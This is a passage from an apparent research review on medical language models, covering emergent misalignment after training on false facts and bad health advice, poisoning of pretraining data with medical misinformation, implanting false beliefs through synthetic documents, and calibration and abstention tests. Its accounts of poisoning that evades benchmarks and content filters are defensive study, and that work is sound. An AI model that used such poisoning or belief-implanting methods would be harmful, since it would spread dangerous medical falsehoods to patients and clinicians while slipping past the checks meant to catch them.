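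The truth signal can't be harmful in itself, though. Training on the true versions should not have removed it, and the models trained that way gave misaligned answers no more often than the parent model did. If the explanation is right, the problem comes from the conflict between what a model encodes as true and what it was trained to output.

### Whether surviving belief causes the misalignment

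The matched datasets are good evidence that training on the false versions caused the misalignment. The evidence that the amount of misalignment depends on how strongly the model still believes the true versions is weaker, because the researchers could not set that belief directly. It varied from fact to fact, and the facts differ in other ways. For example, a false claim about the world's largest ocean is more absurd than one about a Nobel prize, and training on absurd answers might make a model behave strangely regardless of what it still believes.

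Villegas-Suarez and colleagues generated a second set of answers for each false claim to hold the fact constant. For this set, they described a coherent world in which the claim was true and told the answering model that it knew this. After training on these "immersive" answers, most models had a surviving belief below zero, and misalignment was lower for 11 of the 12 facts.

The causal account predicts this, but changing the framing affected more than belief. A classifier that only counted words distinguished the two sets of answers with 89% accuracy. For the seven facts that the researchers examined more closely, the original answers also scored higher on a measure of sycophancy. Text from a model instructed to mislead may carry traces of those instructions, and a model trained on the text may learn them. Surviving belief also can't be the whole explanation, because models with the same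 surviving belief were less misaligned after immersive training.

The two experiments also had opposite probe results. In the experiment with five levels of wrongness, the probe separated true answers from trained ones less well as misalignment rose. In the single-fact experiment, it separated them better. Both results fit the idea of internal inconsistency, since the measures disagree in each case, but the idea needs a stricter test because it would fit either outcome.

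Researchers could run such an experiment by implanting a false claim with synthetic documents and then training the model on the original, misleading answers, so that only the model's prior belief would differ. If misalignment fell, the case that belief is a cause would be much stronger. The experiment should also include training methods other than LoRA and models other than Qwen and Gemma, since Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only those.

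The results show that screening training text for harmful content isn't enough. Two automated filters flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any false-fact dataset, but flagged 76% and 96% of a set of bad medical advice. One of them, Llama Guard, also flagged 18% of a set of good medical advice, so it was partly reacting to the topic.

### Bad medical advice

False medical advice can hurt people who follow it, so training a model on it could cause misalignment through the advice's harmful content as well as its falsehood. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health. For each question, they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong health advice,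 but not after training on the correct advice.

Wang and colleagues found that training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice, which seems to contradict the maths results of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. The difference may come from scoring, because Wang and colleagues counted absurd or satirical answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more such answers.

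They looked for what had changed inside the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These interventions are stronger evidence of causation than the correlations in *Knowingly Wrong*, but they concern a persona rather than a belief about any particular fact.

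Wang and colleagues also trained models on correct and subtly wrong health advice mixed in different proportions. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong, but the toxic persona feature became more active at only 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. Brief training on correct health advice largely reversed the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. After 35 steps, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

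Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, whereas training on insecure code had consistently misaligned only two. Larger models generally lost more alignment, with a correlation of 0.90 between model size and the loss.

Part of this result may be less surprising than it looks, because the alignment test asked models to complete sentences, some about human safety and welfare. A model that has learned to be reckless with patients will do badly on those sentences even if its recklessness has not spread beyond its training topic.

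The truthfulness results are more relevant to the separation of fact from falsehood. Seven of the 12 models scored worse on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. The other five did not, so a model can learn to give dangerous advice without becoming measurably less truthful on general questions. TruthfulQA tests only a model's answers, so it can't show whether the seven models still encoded the truth.

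Schreiber and Goldstein also looked for points in training at which a model had learned most of the task but had not yet been damaged. They report that stopping early could have preserved truthfulness in four of six cases while keeping at least 90% of the training progress. That count omits a seventh model, which had no safe stopping point, so the success rate is four in seven. For alignment, no model had a safe stopping point at or beyond 90% of the progress, and the last safe point came, on average, after only 39%.

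### Small amounts of misinformation

Even a small amount of false text in a training corpus can do harm. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of text for pretraining language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors.

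The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% rise in harmful responses, with no change on standard language benchmarks. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* similarly reports that, after medical fine-tuning, harmful recommendations became more common as the share of bad examples grew, while scores on three medical question sets stayed level.

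In a continued pretraining run of 20 billion tokens, 0.001% of the tokens would be 200,000, or about 400 documents of the length used by Slocum and colleagues, who needed at least 2,000 to implant a single claim. The two findings are compatible because Alber and colleagues measured a modest rise in the error rate, not the complete replacement of a fact the model already knew.

Models may be especially vulnerable to false claims about rare topics. The study's supplement shows that specific drug names are among the least frequent medical terms in The Pile, so there are few correct statements to offset a false claim about a rarely mentioned drug.

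### Errors in ordinary medical corpora

Most of these datasets are very different from the text developers use to train medical models. Language models wrote the bad advice on request, and in the main experiments every answer was wrong. A journal archive contains mostly accurate statements written in good faith, and its errors don't all support the same false claim.

Wang and colleagues tested this difference by training GPT-4o on human-written material with natural flaws, including poor answers to maths questions and real code with security holes. Some of the models became incoherent. Those that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, and their toxic persona feature was not very active. None of this material was medical, but the result suggests that scattered, accidental errors are much less likely to cause broad misalignment than deliberate ones.

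Outdated consensus is probably a bigger problem than scattered errors. In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, false claims took hold most deeply when they were plausible and widely repeated, and a discredited claim in an archive of older articles can be both. A specialist model trained on such an archive may encode the old claim as true, and a truth probe would then not flag it.

Correcting the model afterwards could cause the opposite problem. Training it on a few questions and answers about the new guideline might teach it to state the new advice while it still encodes the old. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues link that combination to misalignment, though they have shown this link only for false claims, using answers written to mislead. They recommend testing both whether a model can repeat an update and whether it has adopted it. Varied documents explaining why the guideline changed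 would probably work better than question-and-answer pairs, since Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents made models better at applying an implanted claim in other contexts.

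## Calibration tests of specialist models

A hospital could use a model's confidence to decide which answers a clinician should check. This works only if confidence matches accuracy, and fine-tuning can make the two diverge even when the model's answers stay the same. Few studies have compared a medical model's calibration with that of a closely related general model, and their results conflict on whether medical training makes overconfidence worse.

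### How calibration can fail while the ranking survives

A language model gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two possible answers, the confidence in the chosen one depends only on d, its logit minus the other's:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

With two answer options, a logit difference of 0.405 gives a confidence of 0.60, and a difference of 1.386 gives 0.80. If fine-tuning doubled every logit, the differences would double too, and the confidences would rise to about 0.69 and 0.94. The model would still choose the same answers.

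Suppose the model answers 50 questions at each confidence level and gets 30 right at the lower level and 40 at the higher. Before the doubling, its ECE is zero. Afterwards it is still right 60% and 80% of the time, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.09 and 0.14, and the ECE is about 0.12. AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (counting ties as half), stays at 0.62 because the order of the answers hasn't changed. But a hospital that sends every answer with confidence below 0.65 to a clinician would go from checking half the answers to checking none, and would miss the 20 wrong answers in that half.

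This damage is easy to repair, since halving the logits restores the old confidences. Temperature scaling generalises this by dividing all the logits by one number, T, chosen to fit a set of labelled examples. A fall in AUROC is more serious because, with two options, dividing the logits by T cannot reverse it.

When questions have more than two options, doubling the logits can somewhat change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. An answer with confidence 0.50 stays at 0.50 if a single other option holds the rest, while an answer with confidence 0.46 rises to about 0.69 if three other options split the rest evenly.

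### UltraMedical and medical jargon

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, September 2026) offers the closest comparison on medical text. It compared the general assistant Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a medically fine-tuned model of the same size and architecture. Both models read notes from health records. In one task they chose a term's definition from five similar options, and in the other they decided whether a term was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand.

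| Task | Guessing | Instruct (95% interval) | UltraMedical (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the definition | 20% | 76.1% (73.8–78.2) | 74.1% (71.8–76.3) |
| Identify jargon | 50% | 58.8% (57.0–60.6) | 53.1% (51.3–54.9) |

The definition task is weak evidence of any loss of accuracy, because the intervals overlap and the gap shrank to 0.3 points when Keng and Sun removed the line telling the model it was a clinical assistant. The difference on the jargon task is clearer, but UltraMedical did barely better than guessing.

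UltraMedical was also more overconfident on both tasks. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy was most visible in its high-confidence answers, which users are most likely to trust.

On the jargon task, UltraMedical and Instruct disagreed on 565 terms. In 563 of these, UltraMedical labeled the term jargon and Instruct did not. UltraMedical was wrong on 368 of the 565, and 367 of those errors were ordinary terms it labeled jargon. Instruct was wrong on the other 197, and 196 of those errors were jargon terms it missed.

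This looks more like a constant added to the logit for "jargon" than like doubled logits. Adding a constant changes some answers as well as the confidence, but keeps the terms in the same order from least to most jargon-like. An AUROC for each model would show whether the order survived. UltraMedical was also more confident in its mistakes than Instruct was. When UltraMedical alone was wrong, its two logits differed by 3.04 on average, while Instruct's differed by 1.64 when it alone was wrong. By the formula above, those differences correspond to confidences of about 0.95 and 0.84.

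The labels on this task are debatable, though. All the terms came from a collection of words that experts had marked as difficult for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun reclassified a term as "not jargon" if its medical definition was close to an everyday one in Wiktionary. The terms counted as UltraMedical's errors therefore include some, such as "vaccination", that the experts had marked as difficult. Doubtful labels might also help explain why both models scored so low.

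To see what differed inside the models, Keng and Sun split the logits into direct contributions from 1,024 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 32 feed-forward blocks. They measured how accurately each of these components would answer on its own. The same four components ranked highest in both models on the definition task. Agreement between the two models' rankings, where 1 means identical, was 0.72 for definitions and 0.59 for jargon.

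They then learned a new weight for each component and left everything else unchanged. UltraMedical's accuracy on the jargon task rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, largely because the procedure reduced the weights of two components that favoured the answer "jargon" to nearly zero. Instruct's accuracy fell by one point with the same procedure. Keng and Sun conclude that the medical model weights existing components differently and has not reorganised its knowledge.

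That would mean the fault lies in expression, which is consistent with the probing results of Shi and colleagues. But the method measures only what each component adds directly to the output, so it would miss a component that changed the input to later layers. Keng and Sun accept that such reorganisation remains possible.

It is also uncertain whether UltraMedical was trained from Instruct. According to *UltraMedical* (2024), the developers trained the earlier Llama 3 versions from Meta's base models, using about 410,000 medical examples and 190,000 general ones. If they did the same with Llama 3.1, Instruct and UltraMedical were trained separately from the same base model, and their differences reflect different general assistant training as well as medical training. Keng and Sun tried to train their own controlled medical version, but the results were too unreliable to use.

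### MedGemma on a residency exam

MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma-3-27B, shows the opposite change in confidence. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave both models 1,552 questions from the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training. They measured confidence as the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. The 2025 exam took place after both models were released, so its questions could not have been in their training data.

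| Exams | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | Gemma-3-27B | 75.6% | 0.988 | 0.234 | 0.792 |
| 2018–2024 | MedGemma-27B | 72.9% | 0.941 | 0.214 | 0.799 |
| 2025 | Gemma-3-27B | 76.8% | 0.990 | 0.222 | 0.854 |
| 2025 | MedGemma-27B | 77.8% | 0.941 | 0.163 | 0.812 |

Across all the exams, MedGemma's ECE was 0.026 lower than its parent's and its accuracy 2.3 points lower. Its AUROC was only 0.002 higher, with an interval from −0.025 to +0.028. Medical tuning lowered the model's confidence without making it any better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, which is close to the logit example in reverse.

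The lower ECE brought no benefit on the exam. A right answer earns three points and a wrong answer loses one, so an answer with probability p of being right is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 points on average, and answering a question is better than leaving it blank whenever p is above 25%. Even MedGemma's least confident tenth of answers were right 37% of the time.

Mistakes do more harm in clinical use. If a wrong answer lost nine points and a right one gained one, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above 90%. Gemma's average confidence is well above 90%, but its accuracy is 76%, so it would lose about 1.4 points per question if it answered everything.

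*A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) compared Gemma-3-27B with a text-only version of MedGemma on finding the sentences in a clinical trial report that meet each item of a reporting checklist. When the models were prompted for their confidence, Gemma's averaged 83.9% and MedGemma's 83.1%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.777 for Gemma and 0.742 for MedGemma.

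Those large errors come mostly from the accuracy measure, which counted a sentence as correct only if it closely matched one that experts had chosen. The average scores were 0.062 and 0.089. Subtracting these from the average confidences gives exactly the reported ECEs, so MedGemma's advantage comes mostly from selecting sentences slightly better.

However, the correlation between confidence and performance was lower for MedGemma (0.077) than for Gemma (0.181). Both correlations are low, and the strict scoring makes them hard to interpret, but they are a reason not to assume that medical tuning always preserves the confidence ranking.

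UltraMedical was more overconfident than its general counterpart, while MedGemma was less overconfident than its counterpart on the exam. Medical training therefore doesn't seem to consistently raise or lower confidence. The training recipe probably matters more than the subject, but none of these comparisons varied the recipe while holding the medical text constant.

### Medical image questions

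*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for models that answer questions about medical images. The study gave four models 1,179 closed questions about scans and other images and asked for their confidence in each answer.

| Model | Type | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 44.28% | 0.49 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | General | 32.70% | 0.56 |
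| Molmo | General | 27.68% | 0.52 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 25.62% | 0.50 |

The paper contrasts LLaVA-Med with Molmo and suggests that supervised fine-tuning on specialist data may harm calibration. But differences in the two models' design or general training data could also affect calibration. The gap shrinks from 16.6 points to 11.6 when LLaVA-Med is instead compared with LLaVA-NeXT, a closer relative. MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained with reinforcement learning, has the lowest error of all.

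ECE also depends on accuracy. Suppose two models both state 90% confidence on every question, but one is right 46% of the time and the other 62%. Their ECEs are 44% and 28%. A weaker general model with no medical fine-tuning would therefore look as badly calibrated as LLaVA-Med.

Medical models can also do better in comparisons across families. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) found that the medical models Meditron-7B and MeLLaMA-13B were better calibrated on medical statements than several general models. That result has the same weakness, since some of the general models came from other families and had only about three billion parameters.

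General models are overconfident about medical images too. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight general models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. They measured confidence by asking each question 20 times and counting how often the model gave the same answer. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points in every model, and larger models were no better calibrated overall. So overconfidence in a medical image model isn't enough to show that medical fine-tuning caused it.

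### Instruction tuning and the choice of baseline

Turning a base model into an assistant already harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on general multiple-choice questions. It tested the tuned versions with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks text as the user's or the assistant's.

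For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE was 0.066 in the base model, 0.118 in the tuned model without the template and 0.167 with it. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.103, 0.223 and 0.245. Across all six models, tuning raised ECE by 0.13 on average and the template added almost 0.03 more, although accuracy improved. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues counted the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one, so these values can't be compared with those from the Spanish exam.

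The effect is large enough that the choice of baseline matters. If a developer fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model into a medical assistant with an ECE of 0.12, its calibration would be almost twice as bad as the base model's but better than that of Meta's own assistant. Neither comparison would isolate the effect of the medical content, because the developer's model would also have learned to follow instructions.

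A better baseline would be a non-medical control model trained on the same general instructions, like the one proposed above for truth probes. If the developer starts from a finished assistant, that assistant is the natural baseline, and the researcher should use the same template for both. UltraMedical's overconfidence is hard to attribute because it may come from the medical questions, the general instructions mixed in with them, or later training on preferred answers.

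### How the scoring rule changes the result

Even with the right baseline, a measured difference in calibration may depend on how the researcher computes confidence. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (Rasmussen and Qin, 2026) compares BioMistral-7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on labeling 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions. It tests both models with two prompts and three levels of numerical precision.

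The label names are three to five tokens long. Two common ways to score a label of this kind are to add up the log probabilities of its tokens, or to divide that sum by the number of tokens so that length alone does not lower the score. With either method, the five scores are then converted into probabilities.

| Scoring rule | BioMistral: average ECE | Mistral-Instruct: average ECE |
|---|---|---|
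| Sum of log probabilities | 0.097 | 0.237 |
| Average per token | 0.290 | 0.096 |

The medical model appears much better calibrated than the other model when scored with sums, but much worse when scored with averages. Changing the rule moves the models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

Suppose two labels each have four tokens and their summed log probabilities are −2 and −6. The difference is 4, which gives a confidence of 0.98 in the first label if these are the only options. Averaging over the tokens instead gives −0.5 and −1.5, so the difference is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. Because both labels have four tokens, averaging has the same effect as dividing the sums by a temperature of 4.

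When Rasmussen and Qin fitted temperatures to the summed scores, they got values of 2.2 to 4.6 for Mistral-Instruct but only 1.25 to 1.67 for BioMistral. Dividing by three to five is therefore about right for Mistral-Instruct but probably too much for BioMistral, whose confidence would end up too low. With the fitted temperatures, both models had ECEs of roughly 0.06 to 0.11, so most of the difference between them disappeared. The fits used only 200 examples, and Rasmussen and Qin did not fit temperatures to the averaged scores, so the explanation remains untested.

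The models are not a matched pair either. BioMistral was built from version 0.1 of Mistral-Instruct (Labrak, Bazoge et al., 2024), but Rasmussen and Qin compared it with version 0.3, which they ran without its chat template. They also used test examples to help choose their main prompts. Their results are good evidence that the scoring rule matters, but poor evidence about how continued pretraining affects calibration. A comparison that reports AUROC and ECE under both rules, before and after temperature scaling, would be much harder to misread.

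### Restoring calibration

The simplest remedy is to rescale the confidences using labelled examples. Byun and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve that maps a model's confidence to the chance that its answer is right. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. AUROC didn't change, because the curve preserves the ranking of answers by confidence.

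They had to add new information to improve the order. They altered the image and measured how the model's output changed, as a sign of whether the answer depended on the image. Combining this measure with confidence raised AUROC by 5.3 points on average.

Labelled medical answers are expensive, so Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, use the base model as a reference instead. The tuned model writes an answer as usual, and the base model then reads it. The confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens:

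confidence = (1/n) Σ P_base(token t | question and earlier tokens),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. A cheaper version trains a linear map from the tuned model's last-layer activations to the base model's, which avoids running the base model each time.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the full method cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.173 to 0.031 on one set of trivia questions, close to the 0.023 that temperature scaling achieved with labels. On a harder set, the method cut ECE only from 0.526 to 0.296, while temperature scaling reached 0.091.

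The method has a weakness when applied to specialist models. If medical fine-tuning taught the model a correct fact about a new drug, the base model would probably give that fact low confidence because it is unfamiliar. It might give low confidence to an invented drug's details for the same reason, so its confidence wouldn't show which of the two is false. Tan and colleagues tested general assistants, so the size of this problem in medicine is unknown.

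Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models gave higher confidence to an answer in the assistant's turn than to the identical answer in the user's turn. The gap averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers elicited confidence. Moving the answer to the user's turn before asking how likely it is to be right therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

Developers can also try to prevent the damage during fine-tuning. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on equal-sized question sets containing different shares of facts it already knew. The more known facts a set contained, the more overconfident the model became. With known facts, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising, whereas the two rose together with unknown facts. Confidence also separated right from wrong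 answers less well after training on known facts, with an AUROC of 0.77 at step 600, compared with 0.85 after training on unknown facts.

Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts makes a model worse at facts it used to get right, which is a reason for developers to train on familiar material. But familiar material seems to inflate confidence, and deleting it doesn't reliably help. Removing a quarter of the known examples improved calibration on one question set and worsened it on another.

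Wang and colleagues instead keep all the examples and add a penalty for the known ones:

loss = ordinary training loss + I × α × calibration penalty.

Here I is 1 if the model already gives the right answer a high enough probability and 0 otherwise, and α sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages extreme confidence, for instance by setting the training target slightly below 100%. In Llama3-8B, the method reduced ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss of performance. The seven training tasks included the medical entrance questions of MedMCQA. On those questions, the method sorted known from unknown examples correctly only 84% of the time, compared with about 99% on multiple-choice tasks.

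Somers and Kim (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models for Uncertainty Quantification*, go further and update the weights only when the model does not yet know an answer well enough. They argue that seeing a fact repeatedly doesn't make it more correct. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary fine-tuning on general exam questions increased overconfidence, while their conditional method produced underconfidence. Underconfidence is usually the safer error in medicine, but it means clinicians have to check more correct answers. The conditional method also spread the confidence scores more evenly, which should make later rescaling easier.

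A developer can instead train the model to report its confidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama3.1-70B, using general knowledge and maths questions. Calibration improved, and the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, including on medical and legal questions, which were outside the training subjects. Accuracy stayed about the same. Unlike temperature scaling, this training could help a specialist model whose confidence has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but someone would first have to test it on a model already fine-tuned on medical data.

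## Abstention tests of medical models

A hospital can withhold a specialist model's low-confidence answers, but it would be simpler if the model declined to answer when it should. General models often fail to abstain on medical questions too, so a specialist model's low abstention rate is evidence of damage from fine-tuning only if the model abstained more before it was fine-tuned.

### How the tests work

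Researchers have several ways to create questions that a model should decline. They can leave out a fact the answer depends on, such as the dog's weight in the prednisone example, or ask about a drug that doesn't exist. With a multiple-choice question, they can delete the right option or show the options without the question.

Many tests add an explicit option such as "I abstain" because a multiple-choice format otherwise forces an answer. Some use "None of the provided options" instead, which tests something different. That option is correct only if every other answer is wrong, and recognizing this can take as much knowledge as finding the right answer.

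A test also needs answerable questions to measure over-abstention, which means abstaining when the right answer is among the options. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark for Arctic science, includes them by presenting each question twice, with the same three wrong options and an abstention option. One version also contains the right answer, and the other has a fourth wrong option in its place. Abstaining on the first version counts as "false abstention".

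This rule penalises a model for declining an answerable question even when it can't answer it correctly. A stricter definition counts only questions that the model answered correctly before further training. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answerable questions right, and after further training it declines 30, including 10 of those 70. Its over-abstention rate is 30% (30 of 100) by the first definition and 14% (10 of 70) by the second. The second is fairer for comparing a parent model with a specialist when they can answer different questions.

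The scoring rule can also make abstention worthwhile. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a radiology test of 200 cases in which a confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Under this rule, abstaining scores better on average than answering confidently when the chance of being right is below 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, although Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy.

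### How rarely general models abstain

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, built the MedQAbstain benchmark from standard medical exam questions. They removed the right answer, added an "I abstain" option and described the choice as safety-critical, with clinical consequences. State-of-the-art models still rarely abstained, even when the question was hidden.

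The hidden-question result is the most informative about the cause. A model given only a list of diagnoses has no patient to apply its medical knowledge to, so a loss of knowledge can't explain why it picks one. The cause seems to be a tendency to answer whenever the format calls for an answer.

Exams may reward that habit. For *ReMedQA*, a separate benchmark, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) gave three general models the four answer options from ordinary medical questions, without the questions themselves. The models typically chose the right option 40% to 50% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, presumably by using cues in the wording of the options.

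Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct choice from 500 questions in MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and 490 in AfriMed-QA. The five frontier models they tested picked an answer anyway 55–81% of the time on MedQA and 53–82% on AfriMed-QA. The models also gave inappropriate answers to 78% of 191 open-ended questions that physicians had written to trick them. Prompts that stressed safety reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

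*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted the right option from questions and allowed eleven models to answer "none". The models gave false answers between 12% and 97.5% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest false-answer rate on every benchmark, but it still answered 54% of the unanswerable questions on MedXpertQA-MM, the medical benchmark.

Knowing the answer to a question doesn't reliably stop a model from choosing an invalid option when no valid one is offered. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) warned models that there might be no valid option and that choosing an invalid one would lose them a point. GPT-5-mini still chose an invalid option 12.8% of the time when the right one was removed from questions it had solved consistently. For GPT-4.1-nano, the figure was 45.5%.

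### Offering a way to abstain

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested open models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families and four GPT models. They used 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Each question had four versions, either complete or missing its most informative fact, and with or without an option to abstain. They set aside 30% of the questions to calibrate an uncertainty measure and tested the models on the rest.

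The table gives results for MedQA without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. MedGemma-4B is the medical version of Gemma-3-4B.

| Model | Accuracy, no abstention option | Accuracy, with the option | Abstains on complete questions | Abstains when a key fact is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.6% | 26.0% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.0% | 37.4% | 19.4% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3% | 38.1% | 38.2% | 48.9% |
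| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.1% | 54.8% | 13.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% | 68.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Phi-4 | 69.1% | 67.0% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.7% | 37.9% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.6% | 49.9% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The two accuracy columns are for complete questions. Larger models did not consistently abstain more, as the Qwen2.5 rows show. Qwen2.5-7B abstained most, but mostly regardless of whether the fact was missing, and its accuracy on complete questions fell by 16 points when it could abstain. The results also list 0% abstention for the GPT models in every condition, including those with no abstention option, so the zeros may not be measurements.

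Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an option to abstain does far more for safe abstention than scale, prompting or removing information. This is partly true by construction, because the models had to choose a listed option and so could abstain only when abstention was listed. Adding the option can also raise their measure of uncertainty, which is the number of options that conformal prediction leaves as plausible. With step-by-step prompting and no worked examples, conformal prediction kept all five options for GPT-4o on MedQA before the abstention option was added and all six afterwards.

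Prompting has a small effect on average, but a large one on some models. Adding four worked examples, some with abstention as the right answer, raised Qwen3-8B's abstention on incomplete MedQA questions from 13% to 29% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 49% to 22%.

The prompt probably kept abstention rates down, because it stated that exactly one option was correct and asked the models to make their best effort to select it. Some of the incomplete questions were also still answerable. Human annotators judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of 49 incomplete questions. The Qwen models under review abstained on five of those 38 and on two of the other 11.

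Offering an abstention option can also make models abstain on questions they could answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions, and three models then chose it 34.5% of the time while their accuracy fell by about 20 points. Adding it to multiple-choice questions, including MedQA, changed little. A test that asks whether statements about drugs are true, false or unknown therefore especially needs to include answerable statements for comparison.

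### Medical models against their parents

The only direct comparison of abstention rates in these studies is between MedGemma-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Machcha and colleagues report figures for both models in 15 combinations of question set, question version and prompt. MedGemma abstained less in all 15, though the results are not independent because the combinations reuse the same questions.

Part of the difference could be legitimate, because MedGemma makes fewer medical errors and so should abstain less often. On complete MedQA questions without an abstention option, Gemma gets 61% wrong and MedGemma 47%. If abstention fell in proportion to errors, the rate would drop from Gemma's 2.6% to about 2.0% in MedGemma, but the measured rate is 0.6%. Medical tuning may therefore have reduced the tendency to abstain beyond what better accuracy explains, though the two rates correspond to only 18 and 4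 abstentions out of 705 questions.

Fine-tuning did little practical damage because Gemma, the parent model, rarely abstained, and did so slightly less often when a question lacked the key fact than when it was complete.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would be a better parent model to test. It abstained 11 points more often on incomplete questions than on complete ones, so it would be visible if fine-tuning reduced that gap. Testing it and its medical version, Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B, on the same four versions of each question would take little compute.

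*ReMedQA* uses a broader measure to compare three medical models with the models they were fine-tuned from. It presents each question in seven formats, including an open-ended one and one in which "None of the provided options" replaces the right answer.

| Parent and specialist | Average accuracy across formats | Right in all seven formats | Specialist's accuracy when "None" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
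| Llama-3-8B → Med42-8B | 55.1% → 58.0% | 8.9% → 12.9% | 29.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini → MediPhi | 57.1% → 54.9% | 14.8% → 11.6% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B → MedGemma-4B | 48.6% → 52.1% | 6.3% → 3.3% | 5.9% |

Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that specialisation doesn't guarantee reliability, and their results are mixed. Med42 became more accurate on average and more consistent, while MediPhi got worse on both measures. MedGemma became more accurate on average but less consistent.

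The figures also allow a limited comparison of MedGemma with its parent, Gemma, on questions whose correct answer is missing. A question counts as right in all seven formats only if the model got its "None" version right, so Gemma must have got at least 6.3% of the "None" versions right, compared with MedGemma's 5.9%. Gemma's lead is therefore at least about 0.4 percentage points and could be much larger. The same method can't show which model did better in the other two pairs, because the specialists score well above their parents' minimum.

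### Invented drugs and diseases

Questions about invented drugs test the separation of fact from fiction more directly, but few studies have used them to measure abstention in medical models. The multiple-choice test by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad couldn't reveal a loss of abstention in medical models, because general models of the same size almost never chose "neither". The dimicillin question from Mo and colleagues is easier in one respect than a patient's open question, because the option "non-existent drug" suggests that the drug might not exist.

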